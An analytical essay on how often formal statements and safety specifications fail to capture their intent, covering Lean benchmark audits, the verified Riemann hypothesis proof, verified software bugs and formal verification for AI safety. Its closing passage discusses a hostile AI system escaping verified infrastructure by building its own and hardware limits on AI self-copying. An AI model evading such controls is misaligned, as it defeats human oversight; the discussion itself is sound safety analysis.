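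The human-checked translation accuracies come from models well behind today's best. In the study by Poiroux and colleagues, GPT-4o translated 31.0 per cent of the ProofNet test exercises correctly. This rose to 45.1 per cent when it made 50 attempts at each exercise and software discarded those that failed to compile and selected one of the rest. The 2026 results in *Formal Conjectures*, which include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, measure how often a model can prove a statement that is already in Lean, not how accurately it translates. Current models very likely translate better than Herald did, but neither the 2025 scores nor the 2026 proof scores show by how much.

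Better models may also change which errors remain. Ospanov and colleagues classified the failures of o4-mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, and found that about 80 per cent were statements that did not compile. Those failures are harmless because Lean rejects them. As models get better at writing Lean, such failures should largely disappear, and a larger share of the remaining ones will be statements that compile but mean the wrong thing.

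An oversimplified formal statement can pass through the whole process unnoticed. Ospanov and colleagues combined Kimina's translations with Goedel-V2 and obtained proofs that Lean accepted for 77.5 per cent of the original test problems. When they excluded proofs of oversimplified versions, the figure fell to 49.2 per cent, which means that more than a third of the accepted proofs did not solve the actual competition problem.

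### Why the figures cannot be averaged

| Collection | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | About 40% of 488 | Formal statements with any error, including simplifications and hints |
| ProofNet | 118 of 371 (31.8%) | Entries with a mistake in the Lean 4 versions, after three rounds of searching |
| Thirteen versions of five benchmarks | 4,833 findings | Automated warnings, some of them false alarms and some repeated across versions |
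| The same thirteen versions | 398 findings | Faults with a certificate that Lean can check, half of them about axioms |
| Frozen set of solved problems and supporting statements | 14 of 100 | Unfaithful statements that experts had reviewed before release |
| Whole collection of research problems | 291 repairs | Errors that contributors found and fixed, out of an unknown total |
| Herald's translations of miniF2F | 37.3% of 244 | Test problems that a 2025 translator got wrong, according to experts |

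The three rates from audits of existing statements average 29 per cent, and pooling the statements gives 34 per cent. Neither is a meaningful overall rate, because an added hint counts as an error in miniF2F but might not in the frozen set, and the frozen set includes dozens of easy statements of a kind that ProofNet lacks. The automated totals cover miniF2F and ProofNet again, so including them would count the same mistakes more than once. The Herald figure is for one program's output before anyone had corrected it.

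The 14 per cent figure is the closest comparison for a safety specification that its developers consider finished, because experts had already reviewed those statements. The miniF2F and ProofNet figures are a better guide to what a developer might find on inheriting widely used formal statements that few people have checked.

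## The view that careful mathematics does much better

People who build benchmarks write hundreds of formal statements at a time, and a mistake usually results in nothing worse than a misleading test score. Someone can therefore accept that auditors found 14 to 40 per cent of these statements unfaithful and still think mathematicians can do better. A minimum error rate for safety specifications would have to come from mathematicians' most careful work, where, on this view, the error rate is close to zero.

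The best evidence for this view is a recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint (2026) gives his estimate that the work with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody had read it all, so other mathematicians could believe the result only if they trusted Lean to check the proof and themselves to check the statement.

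### The Riemann hypothesis in one line of Lean

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. When the real part of the complex number *s* is greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. This sum doesn't converge for other values of *s*, but there is exactly one way to extend the function to every complex number except 1 and keep it differentiable. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2.

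Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that built the theory of this function in Mathlib and added a formal statement of the hypothesis:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

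Without the clause about −2(*n* + 1), the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the formula correctly gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. Writing −2*n* instead would also have excluded *s* = 0, but this would have been harmless because ζ(0) = −1/2.

The clause about *s* = 1 is there because the zeta function is undefined at 1, while Mathlib's version, like any function in Lean, must return a value there. That value is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. Since it isn't zero, the clause doesn't affect whether the statement is true. The clause is still a sensible precaution, because with it a reader doesn't need to know what Mathlib returns at 1. If the function had returned 0 there, as Lean's division does for 1/0, a statement without the clause would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime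 numbers.

The other side of the equation is a real number, so Lean does not round the 1 / 2 at the end down to 0, as it would with natural numbers.

A mistake inside `riemannZeta` would be more dangerous, because it would not be visible in the statement. Someone might carelessly define the function as the infinite sum. Lean gives an infinite sum that doesn't converge the value 0, so the function would be zero at every *s* with real part 1 or less, and the hypothesis would fail at *s* = 1/3, for example. Mathlib defines the function differently and includes proofs that it equals the sum when the real part of *s* is above 1 and is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1, so a reader who trusts the proofs can be sure that `riemannZeta` is correct at every point that matters.

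Other definitions cause other problems. A Lean version from 2020 used the alternating sum 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, which converges whenever the real part of *s* is positive and equals (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ)ζ(*s*). This sum is easier to define, but the factor 1 − 2¹⁻ˢ has infinitely many zeros with real part 1, so the statement is false unless the formalizer restricts it to real parts below 1.

### Checking the statement apart from the proof

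The day after Alpöge's release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They applied four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on his blog eight days before the release:

1. The formal statement is the right one.
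2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other.
4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a bug in Lean.

Criteria 2 and 4 concern the proof. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof file, which several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted. Two of these checkers, `con-leche` and `con-ron`, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The extra checkers were a reasonable precaution because Lean's developers had dealt with a bug in the kernel a few months earlier.

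For the third criterion, members of the community wrote a short file that contains only the statement of the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. They then used two independent tools to compare it with the theorem in Alpöge's library. One of the tools is called `comparator`. According to its documentation on Reservoir, the catalogue of Lean packages, the person checking supplies a "challenge" file, which states the theorem with `sorry` for a proof. The prover supplies a "solution" file with a theorem of the same name and an actual proof. The person checking also lists the axioms that the proof may use, normally Lean's three standard ones. A solution that assumed the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom or redefined `riemannZeta` as a simpler function would therefore fail the test.

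This comparison is useful only if the challenge file is right, so it mattered that Mathlib's definition was older than the proof. Alpöge and Claude could not adjust the statement to fit what they were able to prove, and others had had time to examine and use it. A list of open problems at the American Institute of Mathematics already stated the hypothesis by referring to Mathlib's definition. The comment beside that entry describes the zeros as those with real part between 0 and 1, whereas Mathlib refers to all zeros except the trivial ones. The two versions agree, but to see this a reader has to know that every zero outside that strip is trivial, a theorem that is well over a century old.

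The arrangement also means that nobody needs to trust the definitions inside the 17 million lines. If Claude had given an intermediate object a misleading name, or defined a standard concept wrongly, the final theorem would still be correct, because its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that people who analysed the library found that the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of it. The rest builds tools, many of which Mathlib lacked. Other researchers at Anthropic have since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, and `comparator` accepted that version as well.

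Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks. unwire.hk reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Those theorems include a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, while the communities' certificate covers only the original. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that some of his checks were still running on 22 November, including another pass by Lean's official kernel over the whole exported proof. The completed checks had found nothing wrong.

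One of Sutherland's checks concerned the statement's meaning. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that he tested whether the proof could be used to derive other propositions known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib's statement had been too weak, he would probably have got stuck. This test is possible only because mathematicians have spent more than a century finding equivalent forms of the conjecture.

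Most of the objections have been about the proof. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human understands the document or can take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The last point concerns how far to trust software, but none of this gives a reason to think that Mathlib misstates the hypothesis.

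The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has neither disputed the result nor awarded the prize. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement that a proof had been "found and formally verified" a moment of enormous historic significance, but said the path to a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. The principles behind the prize rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and the institute still values an unhurried evaluation. The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that these rules date from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided what to do.

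### The less tidy case of Navier–Stokes

OpenAI followed a similar procedure for its September 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes equations. The statement was already in *Formal Conjectures*, so OpenAI did not choose its own target, but someone still had to judge whether its technical adaptations were harmless.

The official problem is also more complicated than the Riemann hypothesis. The equations describe how the velocity *u* and pressure *p* of a fluid change over time:

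∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = ν∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here ν is the viscosity and *f* is an external force. The Clay Institute's description of the problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one would count as a solution. In two of them, *f* is zero and smooth solutions always exist, either in the whole of space or for a fluid that repeats periodically. In the other two, there is a smooth starting velocity and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time.

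OpenAI claimed to have proved that a fluid governed by the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up when a force acts on it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists "Navier-Stokes forced blowup" among the theorems that people have formalized. Even if this result satisfies the official wording of the problem, it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without a force, a question many mathematicians would find more interesting.

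The conditions on the force are easy to get wrong. Suppose a formalizer forgot to require *f* to remain smooth at the moment of blow-up. A prover could then choose almost any velocity field that becomes infinite at time 1 and define *f* as whatever makes the equation hold. The force would normally become infinite too, and the "theorem" would be nearly worthless. The forced problem is hard because the fluid must blow up while the force stays well behaved, so omitting a single condition could remove almost all of the difficulty.

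Mathematicians have been slower to accept this result. The introduction to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says they are debating whether the proof really answers the original question. De Moura himself thinks the remaining distrust is mainly ethical, and notes that the proof passed when members of the community ran it through checkers they had built themselves. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, which relays a BBC report of 2 December, says researchers still have less confidence in the Navier–Stokes proof than in the Riemann one, partly because of claims that OpenAI relied on other people's earlier work more than it had acknowledged. The Clay Institute responded in September to "claims" that the problem had been settled, and in December it was still following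 how mathematicians' understanding developed.

A dispute over credit has no bearing on whether the formal statement is faithful, but the doubt about the original question does. That doubt could mean two things. If the Lean statement matches none of the four official alternatives, somebody has misformalized the problem. If it matches one of them and mathematicians are disappointed because they cared more about the unforced case, the statement is faithful to the Clay Institute's wording, and their complaint is about that wording. The second seems more likely, because even Bastounis and colleagues, who criticise the match between OpenAI's paper and its code, accept that the code proves the theorem. Still, the case shows that people can disagree about the meaning of a famous problem even when its official description runs to several careful pages.

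### Who would review a safety specification?

Software cannot settle the first of Buzzard's criteria, as Lean's developers note in its manual. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities trust the definition because experts in both Lean and number theory vetted it. *Formal Conjectures* requires expert review and adds an outside audit before release.

Writing a faithful specification requires knowledge of both the mathematics and Lean. A number theorist who had never used Lean might not ask what `riemannZeta 1` returns, and a Lean programmer might not know that the alternating sum has extra zeros.

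Good definitions can also be slow to write. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Buzzard recalls a challenge that the mathematician Peter Scholze set for Lean users. The written argument took fewer than ten lines to reduce Scholze's theorem to a statement about undergraduate-level objects. The community formalized the eight-page proof of that statement in six months, but formalizing the reduction took more than a year, partly because Mathlib didn't yet have the concepts it used. AI has made such work far quicker. De Moura says it recently completed Buzzard's planned five-year formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Even so, Buzzard wrote in December 2025 that he had always resisted trusting AI to formalize definitions.

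Some safety specifications have fairly clear counterparts to these reviewers. A developer who wants to verify a firewall could ask network engineers what traffic it should block and ask specialists in formal verification whether the specification requires this. Few of these experts have both skills, and the developer would probably have to pay them.

It is much less clear who should review a definition of harm. Doctors know about injuries and lawyers know what courts have counted as damage, but neither group can settle whether an AI system harms somebody by telling them an unwelcome truth. Number theorists could certify a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis because they agree on what the hypothesis means and everyone else accepts their authority. No profession is in that position with harm. A panel could still catch many mistakes, such as a definition that ignores delayed injuries,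 but on contested cases its approval would show only that its members agreed.

Outside mathematics, the independence of the people who write a specification may be easier to reproduce than their expertise. The people who defined `RiemannHypothesis` had no stake in Alpöge's proof. An AI developer that writes its own safety specification has an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to choose something its system can meet. A regulator could require outsiders to write and publish the specification before the developer begins the proof. The outsiders might still misunderstand what people want, but nobody could weaken the specification later without others noticing.

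### What low stakes do to care and repair

The claim that low stakes inflate error rates is plausible, and OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 offers some support. About 290 of the papers came with Lean code. In around 38 of them (13 per cent), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Buzzard's post as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete.

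The Riemann proof appeared about six weeks later and used the same proof assistant, but dozens of people examined it within a day. Much of the difference plausibly came from how much attention each release received. The comparison is rough, because a missing theorem is much easier to notice than a subtly altered one. OpenAI's reputation was also at stake in October, and it still published early, so an organisation with a lot to lose may still rush.

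Commercial software provides a similar cautionary example. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it and another company had used Lean to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program has run correctly. Gunton (2026) later discussed a bug in that system in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, and concluded that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts. People who rely on a verified system may easily assume that the proofs cover more than they do, even when the specialists who wrote the proofs were careful.

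Low stakes have a second effect, which weakens the optimistic view. They let mathematicians publish a statement, wait for somebody to find a fault and then repair it. OpenAI's October release included three papers without Lean code that their authors later had to retract because of a sign error, and the damage was mostly embarrassment. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed hundreds of misformalizations in public. The low error rate of a mature mathematical library comes partly from many such repairs.

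Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 per cent of first drafts are unfaithful and that each round of use leads people to find and fix half of the remaining errors. After five rounds, 40 × (1/2)⁵ = 1.25 per cent of the statements are still unfaithful. If a developer can complete only one round before the system goes into use, the figure is 20 per cent. In practice, later rounds would probably find a smaller share of the remaining errors because the obvious ones go first. But the same people could still have very different residual error rates depending on how many mistakes they can make in public without serious consequences.

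The number of times a safety specification can be corrected depends on what it guards against. A firewall can be tried on a test network, and if an attacker gets through, engineers can usually correct the rule and restore the damaged machines. If a specification is the last barrier against a catastrophe, nobody can use that catastrophe to improve the next version. Developers would have to find the errors beforehand, through review, simulation and near misses. High stakes should make them try harder at this, but would also prevent them from correcting specifications after they fail, the method mathematicians have relied on most. The 14 faults in the frozen set of *Formal Conjectures* suggest that review alone may not be enough.

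### Short, old and heavily studied

Defenders of the lower bound can also reply that the Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable example, with advantages that a new safety specification would lack. Its formal statement is one line long and uses a well-tested library. Mathematicians have studied the conjecture for more than 160 years, know many equivalent forms of it and have a theorem that identifies the zeta function uniquely.

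Too few famous theorems have been formalized to establish a low error rate by counting. Hales's examples of formalized results include the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres and Fermat's Last Theorem. If there were 20 such statements, including the Riemann hypothesis, and all were faithful, the true error rate could still be substantial. At an error rate of 14 per cent, 20 faithful statements in a row would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 in a row. Confidence in the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis comes from examining it in detail, so it doesn't extend to statements nobody has examined as closely.

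Length is a separate problem from age. In Alpöge's library, people had to trust one line and the Mathlib definitions behind it, and could ignore the millions of lines of proof. A safety specification may also be short, but its meaning depends on the world model, so people have to trust the model too. If the model leaves out a way for a chemical to reach the water supply, a one-line rule against poisoning anyone will not cover it. The method that worked for the Riemann hypothesis would still protect a developer against a proof of the wrong statement, but reviewers would have far more to read.

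The careful cases weaken one version of the lower-bound argument. If enough effort can bring the error rate in mathematics close to zero, then the claim that specifications of harm have a rate "at least as high as in mathematics" would still be true, but it would give a developer little reason to worry, since almost any rate satisfies it. Anyone who expects frequent errors in those specifications would then need to argue from the nature of harm, or from how little time and expert attention the specifications are likely to get.

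## The view that many safety properties are easier to state than theorems

The lower-bound argument assumes a single scale of difficulty, with mathematics at the easy end and every safety specification harder. Someone who verifies software might well reply that no such scale exists. How hard it is to state something faithfully depends on its subject, and a rule about one program's memory can be much easier to state than a conjecture in graph theory.

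An engineer who can't state a safety rule clearly may be able to redesign the machine so that a clear rule is enough, whereas someone formalizing an Erdős problem has to take the problem as it is. For example, if two motors must never run in opposite directions, the engineer can control both with a single direction signal, which leaves hardly anything to specify.

### One property, written out

Suppose a program has set aside a buffer of *n* bytes of memory, starting at address *b*. Whenever the program writes *w* bytes to the buffer, starting at address *a*, the rule against writing outside it is:

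```
b ≤ a ∧ a + w ≤ b + n
```

In words, the write starts no earlier than the buffer and ends no later. To understand this property, a reader only has to know what an address is and how to add. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is also short, but its reader has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

Even this line has a trap like the ones in Lean's arithmetic. A processor stores addresses in a fixed number of bits, so a sum that gets too large wraps round to zero, unlike a sum of ordinary whole numbers. Take 8-bit addresses, which run from 0 to 255, and a buffer of 50 bytes starting at 100. A write of 10 bytes starting at 250 is far outside the buffer, but it satisfies the rule because 250 + 10 wraps round to 4, which is less than 150. Replacing the second condition with *w* ≤ *n* and *a* − *b* ≤ *n* − *w* fixes the problem. The write now fails the rule because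 *a* − *b* is 150 and *n* − *w* is only 40.

The repaired rule still permits a great deal that could go wrong:

- The program may read past the end of the buffer, which can leak passwords.
- It may write the wrong data inside the buffer.
- It may write to the buffer after giving up that memory for other uses.
- It may crash or never finish.
- Another program, or a faulty memory chip, may corrupt the data.

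The rule is faithful despite these omissions, because its author meant to forbid writes outside the buffer and the rule does forbid them. An engineer who also wants to forbid reads outside the buffer can add a second rule of almost the same form. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a program is secure because it satisfies the rule.

### Where the comparison with mathematics reverses

Dalrymple and colleagues sort safety specifications into eight levels by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked, not by difficulty. They don't compare the levels with mathematics; the right-hand column of this table adds that comparison.

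| Level | Specification | Compared with stating a theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing to state |
| 1 | A pool of people judge the system by their intuitions and preferences | Nothing formal to get wrong |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | The rule stays informal |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Often easier |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some terms | The formula may be easy, but nobody can read the learned terms as definitions |
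| 5 | Parts that AI systems write and people audit, combined into a whole | Depends on the parts and on how they combine |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Harder |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | Much harder, and perhaps impossible |

Safety properties become harder to state than theorems somewhere between levels 3 and 6. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, engineers already routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, such as a requirement that a drone stay within a safe region. Their example of a hard case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

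Their paper describes an easy and a hard version of a safe DNA synthesizer. The easy version, listed among the "low-hanging fruit", provably cannot make certain pathogens, which a developer could specify as a list of forbidden sequences. The more ambitious version rejects any sequence that somebody could use to produce something harmful to human health. Specifying that requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease and a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

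Sometimes a whole system is easier to specify than its parts. Engineers may be unable to define formally what it means for a car's software to recognise objects correctly, but they can require the car to keep a certain distance from whatever is in front of it. A proof that the car meets this requirement would still depend on assumptions about how well it detects objects.

Level 3 shows that not every safety property is harder to state than a theorem. But Dalrymple and colleagues define the level as covering properties that are relatively tractable to express, so its existence doesn't show what share of the important properties belong there.

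### Specification errors in verified software

If these properties are easy to state, specifications of working software should contain few mistakes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers. The protocols that keep these copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement, and each system has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code.

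| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Erasing the old snapshot of the data before saving the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | Accepting incorrect programs when a library is incompatible |
| Specification | 2 | A check that can never fail |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The bottom row is the most impressive because Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They also examined the known bugs in mature systems without proofs and found many in the protocols.

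Only two of the 16 bugs were in specifications, which seems to support the view that engineers can specify software well. One of the two was a translation error. In a sample program for Chapar, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, and anyone who can see the message should also be able to see the photo. The programmer meant to check that the photo was there, but the code checked for the message a second time. That line ran only when the message was present, so the check always passed until someone fixed it by changing one word.

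The other bug is harder to classify. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and a server that carries it out twice might, for example, add 2 to a counter instead of 1. IronFleet's code guarded against this, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission. They had set out to prove linearizability, a standard property that, as they understood it, doesn't require a server to carry out each request exactly once. If they were right, the specification was faithful, and anyone who expected more of it had misunderstood what they had proved. Fonseca and colleagues still count the omission as a bug because applications generally rely on the stronger guarantee. Even specialists apparently disagree about what linearizability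 covers.

The count of two also depends on what the specification includes. Fonseca and colleagues define it as the required properties together with the assumptions about the environment, and all 11 shim-layer bugs arose because the unverified code did not behave as the verified code assumed. For example, Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If such mismatches count as errors in the world model, 13 of the 16 bugs lie in the specification or the model, but only two do if they count as ordinary mistakes in unverified code. Either way, far more bugs came from outside the verified program than from the wording of the required property.

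Nine of the shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, which the proofs for Verdi and Chapar were not meant to rule out. Those proofs concern safety in the narrow technical sense that the system never does anything wrong. A crashed server returns no wrong answers, so it still meets that standard. One crash occurred in code generated from the verified Verdi program. A server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind ran out of memory while trying to catch up, and the proof did not cover memory use.

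Three research prototypes are too few to yield an error rate, but compilers are better evidence that people can specify software well. A compiler turns a program into machine code, and its specification takes one sentence: the machine code must behave as the program does. Over three years, testers fed randomly generated programs to 11 C compilers and reported 325 bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a machine-checked proof. The testers found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in a part that its developers had not verified. In one case, CompCert treated −1 as larger than a number that is always 0 or 1.

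They found two more bugs, which came from a gap in CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the 16-bit limit on the number in one instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction containing −44,432, although the lowest 16-bit value is −32,768. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would reject such a number, and it did.

By early 2011, testers had spent about six years of processor time on the development version of CompCert without finding any wrong code, though they had found such errors in every other compiler they tested. So a simple specification, together with a proof, can make a large practical difference. However, the specification is simple only because it relies on long formal descriptions of C and of the processor. The 1999 C standard leaves 114 kinds of behaviour for each compiler's developers to decide, so a specification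 that says compiled code must behave "as the program does" also needs a definition of what the program does.

Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, observes in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that formal specifications are rarely complete. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but also credits formal specifications with preventing a vast number of bugs in Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements.

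### Mistakes in very short formulas

An error count for finished software is a poor measure of how often people make mistakes when they first write a property down. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Little Tricky Logic* using linear temporal logic, or LTL, a small language that adds a few operators to ordinary logic to describe how a system behaves over time. G(*x*) means that *x* holds now and at every later moment, F(*x*) means that it holds now or at some later moment, and X(*x*) means that it holds at the next moment. The formula *x* U *y*, read "*x* until *y*", means that *y* holds at some point and *x* holds at every moment before that. The rule about the two motors, whose speeds are *v*₁ and *v*₂, becomes G(*v*₁ × *v*₂ ≥ 0).

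Two members of the team had attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed it. The team then asked students and researchers to translate short English sentences into LTL and short formulas into English. The sentences described simple things such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

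| Group | Wrong, English to LTL | Wrong, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

All the researchers had used or studied LTL before, and 22 of them worked at least partly in formal methods or verification. They wrote only 58 formulas in total, so the true rate for such people could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 40 per cent.

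These rates are as bad as those for mathematical benchmarks, although the sentences are far simpler than olympiad problems. But there are reasons to discount them. Greenman and colleagues chose the sentences that had caused the most misunderstandings in an earlier round. The students could check only whether a formula was well-formed, not whether it meant what they wanted, and nobody reviewed their answers before they were scored. The rates are therefore for first drafts of formulas for fairly tricky sentences, whereas the 14 per cent from *Formal Conjectures* is for statements that experts had already reviewed.

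The most common mistake was to leave out a G. Without it, the motor rule becomes *v*₁ × *v*₂ ≥ 0, which in LTL applies only to the first moment. The motors could run in opposite directions from the second moment onwards and still satisfy the formula. This specification is far too weak, but it looks almost the same as the correct one.

Some answers were wrong only because the English was ambiguous. Greenman and colleagues intended "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some students reasonably required it to be off first. In the 2021 student group, 18 formulas, roughly 13 per cent of the wrong answers, fitted an unintended reading of this kind. After the team reworded some questions, only one answer from the researcher group had this problem. Clearer English can remove much of this ambiguity, but it doesn't prevent mistakes such as forgetting the G operator.

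Greenman and colleagues seem to make a mistake themselves when they describe a common wrong answer, G(Red) U (not Red), as unsatisfiable. If the red light is on at the start, the formula can't be true, because the light would have to stay on forever and later go off. But if the light is off at the start, the condition after "until" is already met and the formula is true. So the formula means that the light is off at the first moment.

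Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on review. But half of the 2021 students thought that *x* U *y* ("*x* until *y*") allows *y* never to happen. If a specification's author and reviewer share a misunderstanding like this, the reviewer will approve the wrong formula.

A simple intent therefore does not guarantee a correct formula. This fits the 2026 audit of specifications for Lean programs, in which hazards of the language outnumbered misreadings of the English. In the earlier calculation with three probabilities, the simple property did better than mathematics only if people translated it correctly more than about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers in the LTL study got 72 per cent of their formulas right. Experts who review and test a simple rule should do much better, and CompCert suggests they can. But nobody seems to have measured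 the residual error rate for a random sample of software specifications, so the claim that it is lower than in mathematics is a plausible guess.

### Whether the easy properties are the ones that matter

Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that proving easily stated properties would make advanced AI safe. Andrew Dickson argues this in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, with the example of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to guarantee that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50 to 40 per cent.

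Dickson thinks the AI threats that worry people most are far harder to model than a landing. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading group simulated 20 minutes of a single, especially simple cell. With misinformation, it is unclear even what the specification should forbid, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

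A commenter on the post objected that Dickson was attacking a broader claim than his opponents had made, since nobody needs to simulate a human body to stop a synthesizer from making particular pathogens. This defends the easier proposal well, but not the more ambitious one Dickson was quoting, in which a verifier bounds the risk of any harmful use.

Another participant in the discussion, a supporter of proof-carrying code, distinguished between what a program does and what it causes elsewhere. Programmers can already prove that their code never overflows a buffer, and could some day prove that it meets a full description of its behaviour. The buffer rule is easy because it concerns only the program's own memory. But to prove that the code never sends a sequence of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, they would have to write down every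 way in which the rest of the world might be vulnerable. This distinction probably explains the reversal between levels 3 and 6 better than the length or vagueness of the specifications does.

The same problem is milder for computer chips. An engineer can state exactly what a division circuit should return, and in a 2023 project a computer proved one such circuit correct in seven and a half hours. For whole chips, engineers still rely heavily on testing the design with random inputs. Omohundro expects AI provers to change this by formalizing engineers' existing reasons for thinking the whole design works.

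Omohundro, commenting on Dickson's post, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but not with the conclusion. He argued that people can design systems with verification in mind, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. When another reader asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he answered that he was focusing on infrastructure. He wants software without security holes, cryptography that withstands mathematical attack, and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. With provably secure hardware, people could also limit how much computing power an AI system gets and whether it can copy itself.

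This is a serious answer to Dickson, because a rule can prevent harm without mentioning it. A chip that works only in a permitted location restrains an AI system whatever the system is trying to do. But Omohundro's list also includes social mechanisms that AI systems cannot manipulate, and "cannot be manipulated" looks about as hard to specify as harm.

The reader who had asked the question accepted that verified infrastructure could usefully supplement other work on making AI systems pursue the right goals, but pointed out that a hostile AI system could build its own infrastructure underground or in space, where none of the verified protections would apply. Omohundro called this "potentially huge". His long-term designs require every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he conceded that the transition might involve great hardship and loss of life.

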